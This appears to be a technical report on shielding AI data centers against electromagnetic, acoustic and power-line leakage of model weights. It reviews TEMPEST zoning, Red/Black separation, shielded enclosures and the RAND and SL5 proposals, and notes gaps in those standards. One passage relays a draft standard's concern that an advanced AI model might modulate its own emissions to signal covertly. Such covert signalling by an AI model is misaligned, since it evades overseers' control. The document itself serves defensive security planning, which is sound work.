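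A metal enclosure blocks high-frequency sound better than low-frequency sound. The mass law, a standard formula for thin panels, gives a loss of about $20\log_{10}(fm) - 47$ dB, where $f$ is the frequency in hertz and $m$ is the panel's mass in kilograms per square metre. For 1 mm of steel, this is 51 dB at 10 kHz but only 11 dB at 100 Hz. The metal honeycomb that keeps radio waves from escaping through air vents lets sound through. MIRI suggests ducts with right-angle bends, each of which weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB.

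To reduce vibration, MIRI recommends leaving air between racks and putting isolating mounts under them. In theory, a mount with a natural frequency of 10 Hz passes less than a hundredth of a 120 Hz vibration. Rigid pipes and power bars would carry vibration around the mount, so they need flexible sections. To stop sound travelling through the cooling water, MIRI proposes letting the water fall through air into a tank. That would expose the coolant to air and require another pump to restore the pressure. These are large drawbacks for protection against a channel that is mainly useful for planted transmitters.

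An operator can remove unused fibre strands and look for unexplained coils of cable. MIRI also proposes converting the data to an electrical signal and back to light at the edge of the enclosure, so that an instrument outside could no longer shine light into the fibres inside.

Banning personal phones is much cheaper and protects both conversations and keys. The ban should also cover smart watches and wireless headsets, and the operator should remove the microphones from laptops, cameras and conference equipment that stay in the building.

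## How do the TEMPEST standards and zones work?

Under the TEMPEST standards, low-emission equipment, distance and shielding can substitute for one another. A computer that radiates very little can stand a metre from a public corridor, while one that radiates more needs either more controlled space around it or walls that weaken its signal as much as the missing space would have. ZSIS, Croatia's information security authority, divides the work into rating the building, rating the equipment, and setting rules for installing the equipment in the building, and the American system has the same parts.

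The TEMPEST standards protect classified government information, so they do not bind a private AI developer whose weights are not classified. But a developer that wanted to protect against leakage would have few other starting points.

### Three levels of equipment

The main US test standard is the NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), usually called TEMPEST/1-92. Level I is the strictest of its three levels. The NSA considers Level I equipment acceptably protected against both radiated signals and signals that leave along wires. Equipment at Levels II and III is acceptably protected against radiated signals only, and only in a suitably protected place.

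NATO's standard, SDIP-27, has matching levels called A, B and C. The trade website Test & Measurement Tips gives the distances on which the levels are based as 1, 20 and 100 metres. The actual limits are classified, so the last column of the table is an estimate of how much more a device at each level could radiate, assuming its signal weakens with the square of distance.

| US level | NATO level | Assumed distance to the eavesdropper | Extra signal allowed, by estimate |
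|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | 1 m | none |
| II | B | 20 m | 26 dB (400 times the power) |
| III | C | 100 m | 40 dB (10,000 times the power) |

American laboratories measure radiation from 1 metre away for every level, so they test Level III devices against a looser limit rather than from a greater distance. The NSA warns that a device can pass the test and still radiate compromising signals beyond 1 metre.

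The test differs from an ordinary interference test, which limits all radio noise whatever its cause. TEMPEST engineers look for signals that carry the secret data. The procedure that NSA released in 1999, with many deletions, runs roughly as follows:

1. Put the device on a copper or brass plate inside a shielded chamber, to keep out other signals.
2. Run it in all its operating modes, using test messages that are easy to recognise.
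3. Move an antenna around the device to find where it radiates most, then measure from there at 1 metre.
4. Tune through the frequency range and compare what the antenna receives with the data inside the device.
5. Where the two match, measure the strength of the signal against the limit.

A device can therefore emit strong signals and still pass if those signals do not reveal the data. Testers can also skip the comparison and show that every signal the device emits is below the limit.

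### Rating the building

A building's rating depends first on its inspectable space. The NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (TEMPEST/2-95, 1995) counts a place as inspectable if eavesdropping from it is impractical, or if someone has the legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper's equipment. The space is three-dimensional, so the assessment also covers the floors above and below. A developer's fenced land would normally qualify, but an office that another company rents in the same building would not.

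A facility with less than 20 metres of inspectable space is in Zone A, one with 20 to 100 metres is in Zone B, and one with more than 100 metres is in Zone C. The letters match the NATO equipment levels, so Level B equipment suits Zone B. NSA advises that extra precautions may be necessary if a facility has less than 8 metres of inspectable space or shares a wall with outsiders.

Walls can make up for missing distance. Engineers measure how much test signals weaken on their way out of the building, in four bands between 10 and 1,000 MHz, and compare the results with the signal between two antennas 20 metres apart in an open field. A path out of the building that weakens the signal as much as the open field does counts as 20 metres of distance. To count as 100 metres, the path must weaken the signal by another 14 dB.

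If the distance to the edge of the inspectable space is $d$ and the building's attenuation is $A$ decibels, the equivalent open-air distance is

$$d_{\text{eq}} = d \times 10^{A/20}.$$

A Level B device is certified for an eavesdropper 20 metres away. If a room is 8 metres from a public car park and its walls don't weaken the signal, the room is in Zone A and the device's emissions are too strong for it. If the walls weaken the signal by 10 dB in the band where they perform worst, the equivalent distance is $8 \times 10^{0.5}$, or about 25 metres, which puts the room in Zone B, where the device can be used.

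The margin is only 2 dB. If the walls had provided only 7 dB in the worst band, the equivalent distance would have been 18 metres and the room would have stayed in Zone A. A Level C device in the same room would need 22 dB from the walls, 12 dB more than they provide. The official zoning procedure is in TEMPEST/2-92, which is not public, so its arithmetic may differ in detail.

TEMPEST/2-95 combines the two ratings in a grid. It gives separation rules for every combination and warns that three combinations may create hazards.

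| Equipment | Zone A, under 20 m | Zone B, 20 to 100 m | Zone C, over 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | no warning | no warning | no warning |
| Level II | possible hazard | no warning | no warning |
| Level III and all other equipment | possible hazard | possible hazard | no warning |

The bottom row matters most for AI because it includes untested equipment, such as an ordinary GPU server. A hall 40 metres from its fence, with walls that provide 10 dB of attenuation, has an equivalent distance of 126 metres. This puts it in Zone C, where the 1995 guide would let ordinary servers run with no shielding and no warning. Many large AI sites might already qualify, but whether they should depends on how well the guide's assumptions hold there.

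### Red and Black

Even equipment with weak emissions can leak data if a wire that leaves the building picks up its signals. The guide therefore separates Red equipment and wiring, which carry unencrypted secrets, from Black equipment and wiring, which carry only encrypted or harmless data. In an AI data center, every GPU that computes with unencrypted weights would be Red. Storage that holds only encrypted copies of the weights would be Black, as would the lines that carry encrypted traffic out of the building.

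NSA recommends these distances:

| What to keep apart | Distance |
|---|---|
| A Level I Red computer from Black lines that leave the inspectable space | 50 cm |
| Any other Red computer from such lines | 1 m |
| Red wires from Black wires and power lines | 5 cm |
| The same wires, where they run side by side for more than 30 m | 15 cm |
| A Red computer below Level I from a radio transmitter | 3 m |

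In Zones A and B, most of these distances also apply to Black power lines. In Zone C, NSA asks for separation from power lines only if they feed a radio transmitter. The distances come from a 1995 document, which a newer guide, CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13, has replaced for US agencies.

AI racks do not fit these rules well. A standard rack is about 60 centimetres wide, and the cables that monitor and manage the servers run within centimetres of the GPUs, so the two cannot be kept a metre apart. Where equipment cannot meet the required distances, NSA requires a government specialist to review whether filters are necessary. The simplest solution for an AI hall would be to treat each rack as entirely Red and bring the management data out on optical fibre.

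Under the guide, Red and Black fibres may share a cable tray if they are in separate cables with opaque sheaths and no metal strengthening. Metal inside a fibre cable can pick up signals and carry them away. Pipes, air ducts and sprinkler lines can do the same, so they are usually fitted with a non-conducting section where they cross the edge of the inspectable space. In a liquid-cooled hall, that could mean a length of plastic in every pipe to the outdoor coolers.

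A long, thin ground wire can act as an antenna, so NSA limits ground leads in one common design to a twentieth of the shortest wavelength of interest. The limit is 1.5 centimetres at 1 GHz and 6 millimetres at 2,565 MHz, the frequency at which Kraken reports leakage of model weights.

The guide recommends a separate power supply for the sensitive equipment, with no lights or air conditioning on it. It also recommends filters on each machine rather than one large set for the whole building, which costs more and generally works less well. High current can saturate the coils in a filter, so that they no longer block the signal properly.

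NSA does not require filters on the power supply of a building, such as an AI data center, if its transformer stands inside the inspectable space and supplies an average of 100 kilovolt-amperes or more (roughly 100 kilowatts). The guide gives no reason, but in 1995 a load of that size probably meant many machines doing different things, whose signals blurred together on the line.

A single rack of 72 GPUs now draws more than 100 kilowatts, and all 72 may be working on the same job. The rule would exempt almost any AI data center from filters, although NSA probably had a much more mixed load in mind. Filters would not hide the slow rise and fall in power draw during a training run, but they would weaken faster signals, such as those from voltage regulators.

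### Shielded enclosures and intelligence rooms

When equipment emits too strongly and the space around it is too small, the remaining option is a shielded enclosure. The *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, replaced a 1964 specification. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, NSA 94-106 requires metal on all six sides, special doors, filters and treated openings. The enclosure must provide 100 dB of attenuation up to 10 GHz and also weaken electric and magnetic fields at frequencies down to 1 kHz.

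The protection varies with frequency. ETS-Lindgren's datasheet *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), which covers a product sold for NSA 94-106 rooms among other uses, lists the following figures.

| Type of field | Frequency | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz | 20 dB |
| Magnetic | 14 kHz | 56 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 100 dB |
| Electric | 14 kHz to 30 MHz | 110 dB |
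| Radio waves | 30 MHz to 1 GHz | 110 dB |
| Microwaves | 10 to 40 GHz | 100 dB |

An enclosure like this would stop most of the radiation from voltage regulators and from processor and memory clocks, but its thin metal would hardly affect a slow magnetic field, such as one that rises and falls once a second with a training run. Distance helps against slow fields because they weaken quickly away from their source.

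Shielding of 100 dB is far more than the zones require. It would make the 8 metres in the earlier example equivalent to 800 kilometres, while the noisiest certified equipment needs only 100 metres. The surplus is useful if the doors and seals deteriorate, or if nobody knows how much the equipment radiates, as with untested GPU servers.

US rooms for handling intelligence secrets, called SCIFs, follow ICD 705, which also sets the soundproofing grades for meeting rooms. According to In Compliance Magazine, ICD 705 often relies on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, and meeting it does not by itself make a room radio-secure. The government's TEMPEST specialist can require shielded floors and ceilings, filters and special doors. Even then, the room would need substantial changes to reach the performance of NSA 94-106, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency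 Secured Facility Design, Part 2*.

Jaikaran and Benson's memorandum for Congress gives a different impression, describing shielding as part of how the government designs and builds SCIFs. The magazine is more reliable on this point because it compares the two sets of requirements directly and supports the comparison with measurements from two facilities. An AI company that promises "SCIF-level" security is not necessarily promising any particular attenuation.

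### What outsiders can read

Most public knowledge of these standards comes from Freedom of Information Act requests made in the late 1990s. One request covered 22 documents, and the NSA released parts of two.

| Document | What it covers | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST/1-92 | Equipment tests | About half, without the limits |
| SDIP-27 | NATO equipment levels | Names and distances, from secondary sources |
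| TEMPEST/2-92 | Measuring a building's zone | A short summary in TEMPEST/2-95 |
| TEMPEST/2-95 | Installation and Red/Black rules | The 1995 text |
| NSA 94-106 | Shielded enclosures | The 1994 text |

When NSA released the appendices of TEMPEST/1-92, it deleted every page of limits for all three levels and blacked out the highest data rates the standard covers. Only contractors' staff who were US citizens with final security clearances could see the original, so a commercial server maker without such staff could not design to it.

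Other governments differ in how much they publish. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, tells agencies in a public manual to assess emanation threats early in a project, since later changes cost more. Canada became less open in March 2025, when it replaced its installation guide with one that readers must request through official channels, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Emission Security (EMSEC) Guidance ITSG-11A* (2025).

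Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform policy on reducing TEMPEST risks across the US government. The Departments of Defense and Energy both mention the risk in their rules, but it is unclear how far they have put those rules into practice or whether they check compliance. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Technical security* (2010), leaves each agency head to decide whether countermeasures are necessary.

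FIPS 140 is the US civilian standard for cryptographic modules, including the devices in which data centers keep their encryption keys. The 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, described TEMPEST attacks and named special shielding as the defence. The current version, FIPS 140-3, dropped those references in 2019, so a FIPS 140-3 certificate is not evidence that a developer's key storage is safe from eavesdropping with an antenna.

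### Assumptions that GPU clusters strain

Modern hardware is much faster than the equipment these documents describe. In 1992 a fast desktop processor ran at 66 MHz. Kuhn pointed out in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) that signal frequencies had already risen by several orders of magnitude since military organisations introduced the first tests.

The frequency range matters most for zoning, because zoning measurements stop at 1 GHz. The attack that recognised a neural network's layers used a signal at 1.7 GHz, and Kraken used one at about 2.6 GHz. A hall might therefore be rated Zone C without being measured at either frequency. Many walls block higher frequencies better, but gaps and windows can let them through, so the hall would have to be measured at those frequencies too.

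The sample equipment test plan in TEMPEST/1-92 runs to 10 GHz, which covers processor and memory clocks. The copper links between GPUs carry about 200 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, and their signals extend to roughly 50 GHz, beyond both the sample plan and the 10 GHz that NSA 94-106 requires. No publicly reported attack has used these frequencies, and the cables are shielded, but the public standards offer little help in judging the leakage risk from these links.

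The 1992 standard covers serial data, which travels one bit at a time, and has an appendix on equipment that moves many bits in parallel. It also defines "transition density", the number of bits that change between one word of data and the next. BarraCUDA and Kraken predict essentially the same quantity when they search for a weight, so NSA understood the principle decades before anyone applied it to GPUs.

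NSA deleted nearly all of that appendix, so we can't tell from the released text whether the limits account for an attacker who combines many traces. With enough traces, an attacker can make up for the whole difference between 1 metre and 100. The limits may be adequate if NSA allowed for heavy averaging, but if it assumed that the attacker sees the secret only once or a few times, as with a telegram, they may be too loose for weights that stay fixed for months.

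A rack's size also makes the standard test less reliable. At 1 GHz, the far field of a device 40 centimetres across begins about 1 metre away, so a reading at the standard test point gives a fair idea of the signal at 20 metres. For a 2-metre rack, the far field begins at about 27 metres. A reading taken 1 metre from one part of the rack may miss radiation from another part, and the usual formula cannot reliably convert it to a longer distance. The standard allows the metal plate to go on the floor for equipment too large or heavy for a table, but its basic set-up, including the coiled power cord behind the device, suits an office machine better than a liquid-cooled rack.

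The number of racks also matters. TEMPEST/1-92 covers individual equipment, not facilities, and NSA warns in TEMPEST/2-95 that a system can leak even when every unit in it meets the standard. If the 550 or so racks of a 100-megawatt site all work in step, a distant receiver could pick up 550 times the power of a single rack, a gain of 27 dB. That slightly exceeds the estimated difference between Level I and Level II. A hall full of Level I racks might therefore leak about as much information about activity as one Level II rack, though the same does not apply to weights.

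Certification also depends on the equipment staying as it was in the laboratory. Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, tests and approves a computer, monitor, keyboard and mouse as one set. Swapping or adding a component creates a new, untested set that generally has no approval. In the United States, an NSA certificate covers the manufacturer's production and quality controls as well as the product, and accreditation excludes any mode or configuration left out of the test plan.

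That suits a cipher machine that stays in service unchanged for ten years, but operators of a GPU cluster constantly replace failed parts, often update the software and install a new generation of hardware every few years. Even a change of workload can alter what a GPU emits. In the Kraken experiments, larger batches did so by raising the card's clock frequency.

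## What do current AI security plans ask for on emanations?

Two public documents set out emanation protection for AI data centers, and neither is binding. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommends little more than a separate room at SL4 and refers to the rules for top-secret intelligence at SL5. A March 2026 draft standard from the SL5 Task Force goes further and requires shielded rooms, with shielded racks inside them for the machines that use the weights.

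The Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

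| Subject | RAND, SL4 | RAND, SL5 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | Separate room, away from thin shared walls | Equivalent to top-secret compartmented information | Shielded rooms, plus 100 dB racks for systems that use the weights |
| Power line | No separate rule | No separate rule | Dedicated power conditioning |
| Sound | No speakers or audio boards in the machines | Same, by physical removal | Sound Group 3 or 4 walls, no microphones |
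| Planted devices | Monthly sweeps, carried over from SL3 | Weekly inspection of equipment | Two-person access, tamper protection for AI chips |
| Who approves the site | No rule | Government accreditation unnecessary | The company's own security chief or site manager |

### RAND's levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, whose views on side-channel attacks differed widely. It reports that many people think leaking a full set of weights this way is infeasible, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. But it warns that a side channel could leak a key that unlocks them.

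At SL4, RAND recommends protection against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Devices that store or use the weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. This rules out cloud hosting where the developer's machines are not in a separate room. SL4 does not require shielding, filters or any minimum distance.

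RAND deals only with the theft of weights, but a room that met these conditions could still leak a model's structure. Xiao and colleagues recovered such a structure through a concrete wall.

RAND's summary of SL5 lists noise injection and time delays as measures against side channels, and the detailed version applies them to the protected system's external connections. If the time a system takes to answer depends on secret data, an outsider can time many answers and infer the data. Random delays make this harder. RAND also wants the running time of inference not to depend on the values of the weights. None of these measures masks or reduces the signals that the hardware radiates.

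Protection against radiated signals at SL5 therefore depends on the line about top-secret compartmented information. For details, RAND points to the construction specifications for ICD 705 and advises developers to consult the government about the rest. Because ICD 705 leaves shielding decisions to a government specialist, RAND's SL5 sets no specific level of attenuation.

Another SL5 requirement cannot be applied as written. One of RAND's two storage options would keep the weights in sealed devices whose enclosures meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels.

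RAND's rules on planted devices probably protect weights from emanation attacks better than its rules on rooms do, because the successful attacks on GPU weights used a probe beside the chip. SL4 bans phones and laptops near the protected machines. At SL5, staff check equipment about once a week for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables.

RAND also limits the data that may leave an isolated SL5 network to 50 gigabytes a month, an average of about 150,000 bits per second. A thief who captured the whole allowance would need more than eight years to collect 5 terabytes. A covert radio channel running at 1,000 bits per second would add less than 1% to this flow, so it would have to be much faster to matter for stealing weights. But a channel of almost any speed matters for stealing a key, because it bypasses the several people who must approve data leaving by the permitted routes.

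### Red Zones and Weight Enclaves

The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, adds instructions for AI developers to existing controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The control for emanations, PE-19(1), requires an organisation to follow national emissions-security policy according to "the security category or classification of the information". A private developer's weights normally have no classification, so this control alone would set no definite requirement. The draft adds that every Red Zone needs radio shielding to keep signals in, and dedicated power conditioning to prevent analysis of the power line.

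The draft defines Red and Black differently from NSA's guide. In NSA's guide, storage that holds only encrypted data is Black. The draft requires any system with network access to protected information to be in a Red Zone, and allows no network path from a Black Zone to that information. The shielded area is therefore much larger than protecting the weights alone would require. It includes offices from which researchers connect (the draft's example is San Francisco). Those offices could not have wireless devices, cameras or video conferencing, and could have windows only where safety codes require them.

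A Weight Enclave is an isolated network inside a Red Zone. It holds the models the developer has decided need SL5 protection and every system that works directly on their weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into how the models work. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

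Systems that process these models inside an enclave need racks that meet NSA 94-106 or an equivalent as a second layer of shielding. Thiergart and colleagues explain that states can extract information from electromagnetic emissions, and that an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to communicate covertly. The second reason has no counterpart in the older standards, which did not have to cover protected information that might itself send signals.

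The draft contains no measurements of emissions from GPU racks and no calculation to support the 100 dB figure. Its argument depends more on the assumed attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public research. Published experiments are a poor guide to what such an attacker could do. Shielding is also hard to add to a finished building, so a developer that waits for proof may be unable to respond quickly. These are good reasons to plan for shielding, but they do not show how much a site needs.

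Some of the draft's other requirements would also reduce leakage. AI chips in an enclave must encrypt the data they send one another, so an eavesdropper who picked up the signal from a copper link would get only encrypted data. Tamper protection would make it harder to put a probe on the chip. But the chip must do arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, and the security features that buyers must demand from chip makers don't include emission limits or the masking or shuffling of calculations.

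The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, with certificates at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. Such a certificate is not evidence that a device is protected against an attacker who picks up its emissions with an antenna. The devices would stand inside a shielded Red Zone, but the draft does not require shielded racks for them. In this respect keys get less protection than weights, although they are much easier to extract from side channels.

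### References that do not fit

For the shielding and power conditioning of Red Zones, the draft cites TEMPEST/1-92, NSA's standard for testing equipment in a laboratory. The standard's public pages don't specify how much attenuation a wall should provide or which filters to install. NSA covered those subjects in TEMPEST/2-92 and TEMPEST/2-95, which the draft doesn't cite, though it does cite the ICD 705 construction specifications.

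The draft also oversimplifies NSA 94-106 as "100dB from 1kHz to 10GHz". The specification requires less attenuation of magnetic fields at low frequencies, and the ETS-Lindgren enclosure sold for such rooms reaches 100 dB against these fields only at 100 kHz. If the draft's summary were read literally, racks that meet NSA 94-106 would fail it. A supplier would need to know whether the summary or the full specification applies.

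"Power conditioning" also needs a definition. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify whether the equipment must only filter out fast signals or also hide the slow swings in a training run's power draw. Hiding those swings takes much larger equipment.

### What the draft leaves open

Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft, and its appendix lists several unresolved questions that affect emanation security:

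- **The TEMPEST zone of a Red Zone.** If the Task Force followed NSA's 1995 guide, which lets ordinary servers run unshielded in Zone C, many large sites might need far less shielding than the draft now requires.
- **The attenuation of the racks.** The Task Force has not decided between the full NSA 94-106 specification and a reduced one. Even 60 dB, for example, would make a distance of 8 metres equivalent to 8 kilometres in open air. If 550 racks working in step added 27 dB to the signal, the equivalent distance would still be about 360 metres.
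- **The boundary of a Weight Enclave.** The separation could be by rack, by room or by building. The choice affects how many doors, filters and cooling connections need treatment, and whether a technician who opens one rack exposes the others.
- **Shared services.** Red Zones might share power, cooling and fire suppression. Shared wires and pipes could undo some of the separation.
- **Self-accreditation.** The company's chief security officer or site security manager would approve its Red Zones, and the Task Force itself questions whether this gives meaningful assurance.

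Self-accreditation is a particular problem for emanations because a company's own officer may be unable to see the classified limits for equipment. The officer would also be judging a building that the employer is eager to open. An outside specialist with a clearance could help with both problems, but the draft doesn't require one.

### NIST and the other proposals

NIST's draft SP 800-239, published in July 2026, does not mention emanations or TEMPEST. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) does not mention emanations either. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate project, so the omission does not imply that Guo and Tomlinson consider the risk small.

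They do warn about side-channel attacks and malicious "power/thermal attacks" in data centers that several customers share, but propose no specific defence against either. They also describe weaknesses in the small management processor on each server, which reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. An intruder who took over these processors could collect much the same readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, without an antenna or a power meter.

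The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified environments. Until an AI standard exists, it advises developers to start from a proven baseline, such as NIST's control set for high-impact systems, and to document where AI hardware needs something different. The NIST set does not include PE-19 or its enhancement PE-19(1), so a developer who followed this advice would have to add emanation protection separately.

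More detailed proposals are being developed. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a security framework from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and an SL3 standard from RAND. It also lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers that has emanation protection in its title. AI705 is the most likely of the three to resolve the SL5 draft's open questions about zones and attenuation, but neither the text of AI705 nor a later version of the draft appears to be public.

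No leading AI developer appears to have published a commitment to protect against emanations either. The draft's acknowledgments list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former head of cybersecurity at NSA, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse its contents.

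## Is it better to certify the servers or shield the building?

For the GPU servers in a large AI site, shielding the hall or groups of racks is more practical than certifying the servers, because a metal shield works on any equipment behind it, while a certificate covers only one exact configuration of one product. Certified equipment makes more sense for staff computers, which are few, change slowly and are often near a public street.

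| Where the protection sits | What testers measure | Who approves it for classified use | What can end the approval | Effect on neighbours in the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A sample in a laboratory, then each unit briefly | A national authority, or a company it trusts | A new or changed part or cable | At the strictest level, limits what they receive from a metre away |
| Rack | The enclosure, at the factory and on site | The authority, on site | Worn seals, new openings | Separates each rack from the next |
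| Group of racks | The finished enclosure, on site | The authority, on site | Worn seals, new openings | Separates the group from everyone else |
| Hall | The finished enclosure, on site | The authority, on site | Worn seals, new openings | None between machines in the hall |

A private developer needs none of these approvals.

### How certification works

Certification under the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019) starts with a laboratory testing a prototype in full and noting where it came closest to failing. The maker then runs a shorter test, aimed at those weak spots, on every unit it produces. If anyone modifies a certified product, it needs a completely new evaluation.

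Germany's BSI counts a computer with an added or altered part as a new product, but it allows some work on approved computers. A technician may remove a card, but must seal the opening and repeat the short test. A replacement for a failed part must come from the product's parts list, and the computer then needs another short test. If the listed part is no longer available, using even a better version makes the computer a new product without approval.

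Suppose 5% of the 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt site fail each year. Under BSI's rules, the operator would have to run a short test after each of the 2,000 replacements, which is five or six tests a day. The other machines in the hall would interfere with any measurement made there.

Neither set of rules mentions firmware, the built-in software that sets clock speeds and power limits, but the European guidelines call for retesting after any change that might affect a product's approval. A firmware update could well be such a change if it altered a GPU's clock frequency and, with it, the GPU's emissions.

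NVIDIA now releases new GPUs about once a year, and server makers combine them with many other parts. NVIDIA's list of tested systems pairs one Supermicro server with several GPUs and network cards, and under BSI's rules each combination would be a separate product. NVIDIA describes its "NVIDIA-Certified" label as covering function, security and performance, and the label is unrelated to TEMPEST.

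European governments have run into the same problem with ordinary computers. The Council of the European Union found it a significant burden to keep a list of approved products up to date, so it began to list approved companies instead. A company that has proved itself can gain the right to certify its own products, first production units and later prototypes, though the national authority still has to endorse the prototypes.

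Standardized racks offer the best hope for certified AI hardware. A rack such as the Vera Rubin NVL72 has a largely fixed design, so a trusted maker could test one and sell thousands of copies. A company that designs its own racks would have to pay for all the testing itself.

A private developer could not start this process alone in Germany, because BSI accepts an application only with proof that a federal authority needs the product. The European guidelines also limit sales outside the EU of equipment at the two strictest levels.

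### Does a certified GPU server exist?

No maker appears to have announced a certified server with data-center GPUs such as the A100 or H100. A buyer should still check the latest German list, BSI's *List of emissions-tested hardware in accordance with the national zone model* (2025).

The nearest examples are much smaller. BSI's *Liste abstrahlgeprüfter Produkte nach dem Nationalen Zonenmodell* (2020) includes an HPE server with one Quadro P4000 workstation graphics card and a Supermicro computer with an RTX 2080 Ti gaming card. It also lists a chassis with six HP server blades as a single approved set, so BSI can approve systems larger than one server.

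All three are approved only for what Germany calls Zone 2, which for secret data means at least 100 metres of open air or the equivalent. A device with this approval may still leak signals at close range. Liang and colleagues recovered a neural network's layers from a similar gaming card 2 metres away.

Other products show how narrow certification can be:

- Themis, a maker of rugged servers, won Zone 2 certification for two models without an external enclosure. According to VITA Technologies, the models came with dual-core or quad-core processors, but the certified configuration was dual-core.
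- Captec advertises a rugged GPU server as "suitable for use in TEMPEST environments", which is not a claim of certification.
- NSA's *TEMPEST Level I*, a list last reviewed in 2012, contained about 40 products, mostly monitors, printers, workstations and switches. Two were servers.

Certified office equipment is easy to find. SST's *TEMPEST Hardened IT Equipment* lists modified versions of commercial PCs, laptops, monitors, printers and network switches, but has no category for servers. In March 2026, Britain's accreditation body, UKAS (2026), renewed the listing of SST's laboratory for tests at all three NATO levels. Certified manufacturers in Britain must also pass regular production audits, according to the test company TÜV SÜD.

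Neither makers nor governments appear to publish how much more certified equipment costs than ordinary equipment. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* states only that the work needed to reach Level A noticeably raises the price. Even a small percentage increase would be a large sum at a GPU site. If a rack cost $4 million and certification added 10%, a site with 550 racks would pay $220 million more, and would pay extra again with each new generation of hardware.

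### How much a building can replace

Germany's rules match the class of device to the equivalent open-air distance, which includes the effect of walls.

| Equivalent distance to the edge of the controlled area | Device required for secret data | Device required for confidential data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 |
| 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
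| Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

BSI notes that many unmodified commercial devices already meet the Zone 3 limits. To count as 1,000 metres away, a hall 40 metres from its fence would need walls that provide 28 dB of shielding, far less than the 100 dB of an NSA 94-106 enclosure. Hiding the combined signal of 550 racks working in step would take another 27 dB, for a total of 55 dB.

These conditions are stricter than those in NSA's 1995 guide, which has no warning for ordinary equipment beyond 100 metres. BSI also requires each device to be tested before it handles classified data, even in the lowest class. A private developer could use a simpler version of this procedure by measuring one rack of each new generation and comparing the result with what the building can absorb. NSA once ran a similar program for commercial products, called the Zoned Equipment Program.

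A shielded building also protects better against covert channels. Malicious software on a certified server could leak data by modulating a signal that the TEMPEST testers ignored because it carried no secret data at the time. Metal walls weaken the signal whatever software is running.

A certified server stays protected when somebody makes a mistake with the building, such as leaving a door open, which can expose every machine in a shielded hall. It also needs no changes to the building and keeps its protection when it moves to another one. A shield can fail in many places, since every pipe, cable and air vent needs treatment. etm4u's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards* warns that breaking NATO's installation rules, which cover such openings, may invalidate a site's whole accreditation.

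New hardware can also require changes to a shielded hall. If the next generation of racks draws twice the power, the operator will probably need larger filters and more cooling pipes, and should test the shield again after fitting them. The operator would still run only one test on the building instead of thousands on servers.

### Why shielded racks do not fit AI hardware

ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) describes a current model of shielded rack cabinet, which the company tests at the factory and delivers assembled. The cabinet provides up to 80 dB of attenuation.

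| | Model 5261-1 | A current AI rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Two 16-ampere filters, about 7.4 kilowatts at 230 volts | Over 100 kilowatts |
| Cooling | Air vents and four fans | Mostly water |
| Data connections | Fibre panel with 12 openings | At least one network link for each of 72 GPUs |

The cabinet can therefore supply less than a thirteenth of the power. Even one ordinary GPU server could use most of its capacity. Supermicro's *sys 322ga nr* describes a server 13 centimetres high that holds up to eight GPUs. It has three 3,200-watt power supplies, one of them in reserve, so it can draw up to 6.4 kilowatts. If the operator wanted either of the cabinet's two feeds to carry the full load alone, the limit would be 3.7 kilowatts, which this server could exceed.

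The SL5 draft calls for racks that meet NSA 94-106, so it would rule out this model anyway. The model's attenuation falls to 60 dB at 10 GHz, where NSA's specification requires 100 dB, and ETS-Lindgren gives no figure for magnetic-field attenuation.

A larger enclosure could handle a full AI rack. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions for Data Centers* describes custom enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 and have room for a full-height rack or more. It also lists power filters of up to 1,200 amperes. A set of filters that size could carry about 1 megawatt on a three-phase 480-volt supply. An NVL72 is a complete rack with its own frame and coolant pipes, so the enclosure would have to go around it.

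The harder problem is doing this for 550 racks. Each Model 5261-1 has a front and a rear door, so 550 racks like it would have 1,100 shielded doors, plus at least 1,100 openings for water pipes. If technicians opened each rack once a month, that would be about 18 racks a day. Opening a door wears its seals, and staff would have to shut down the rack first or accept that it leaks while they work on it.

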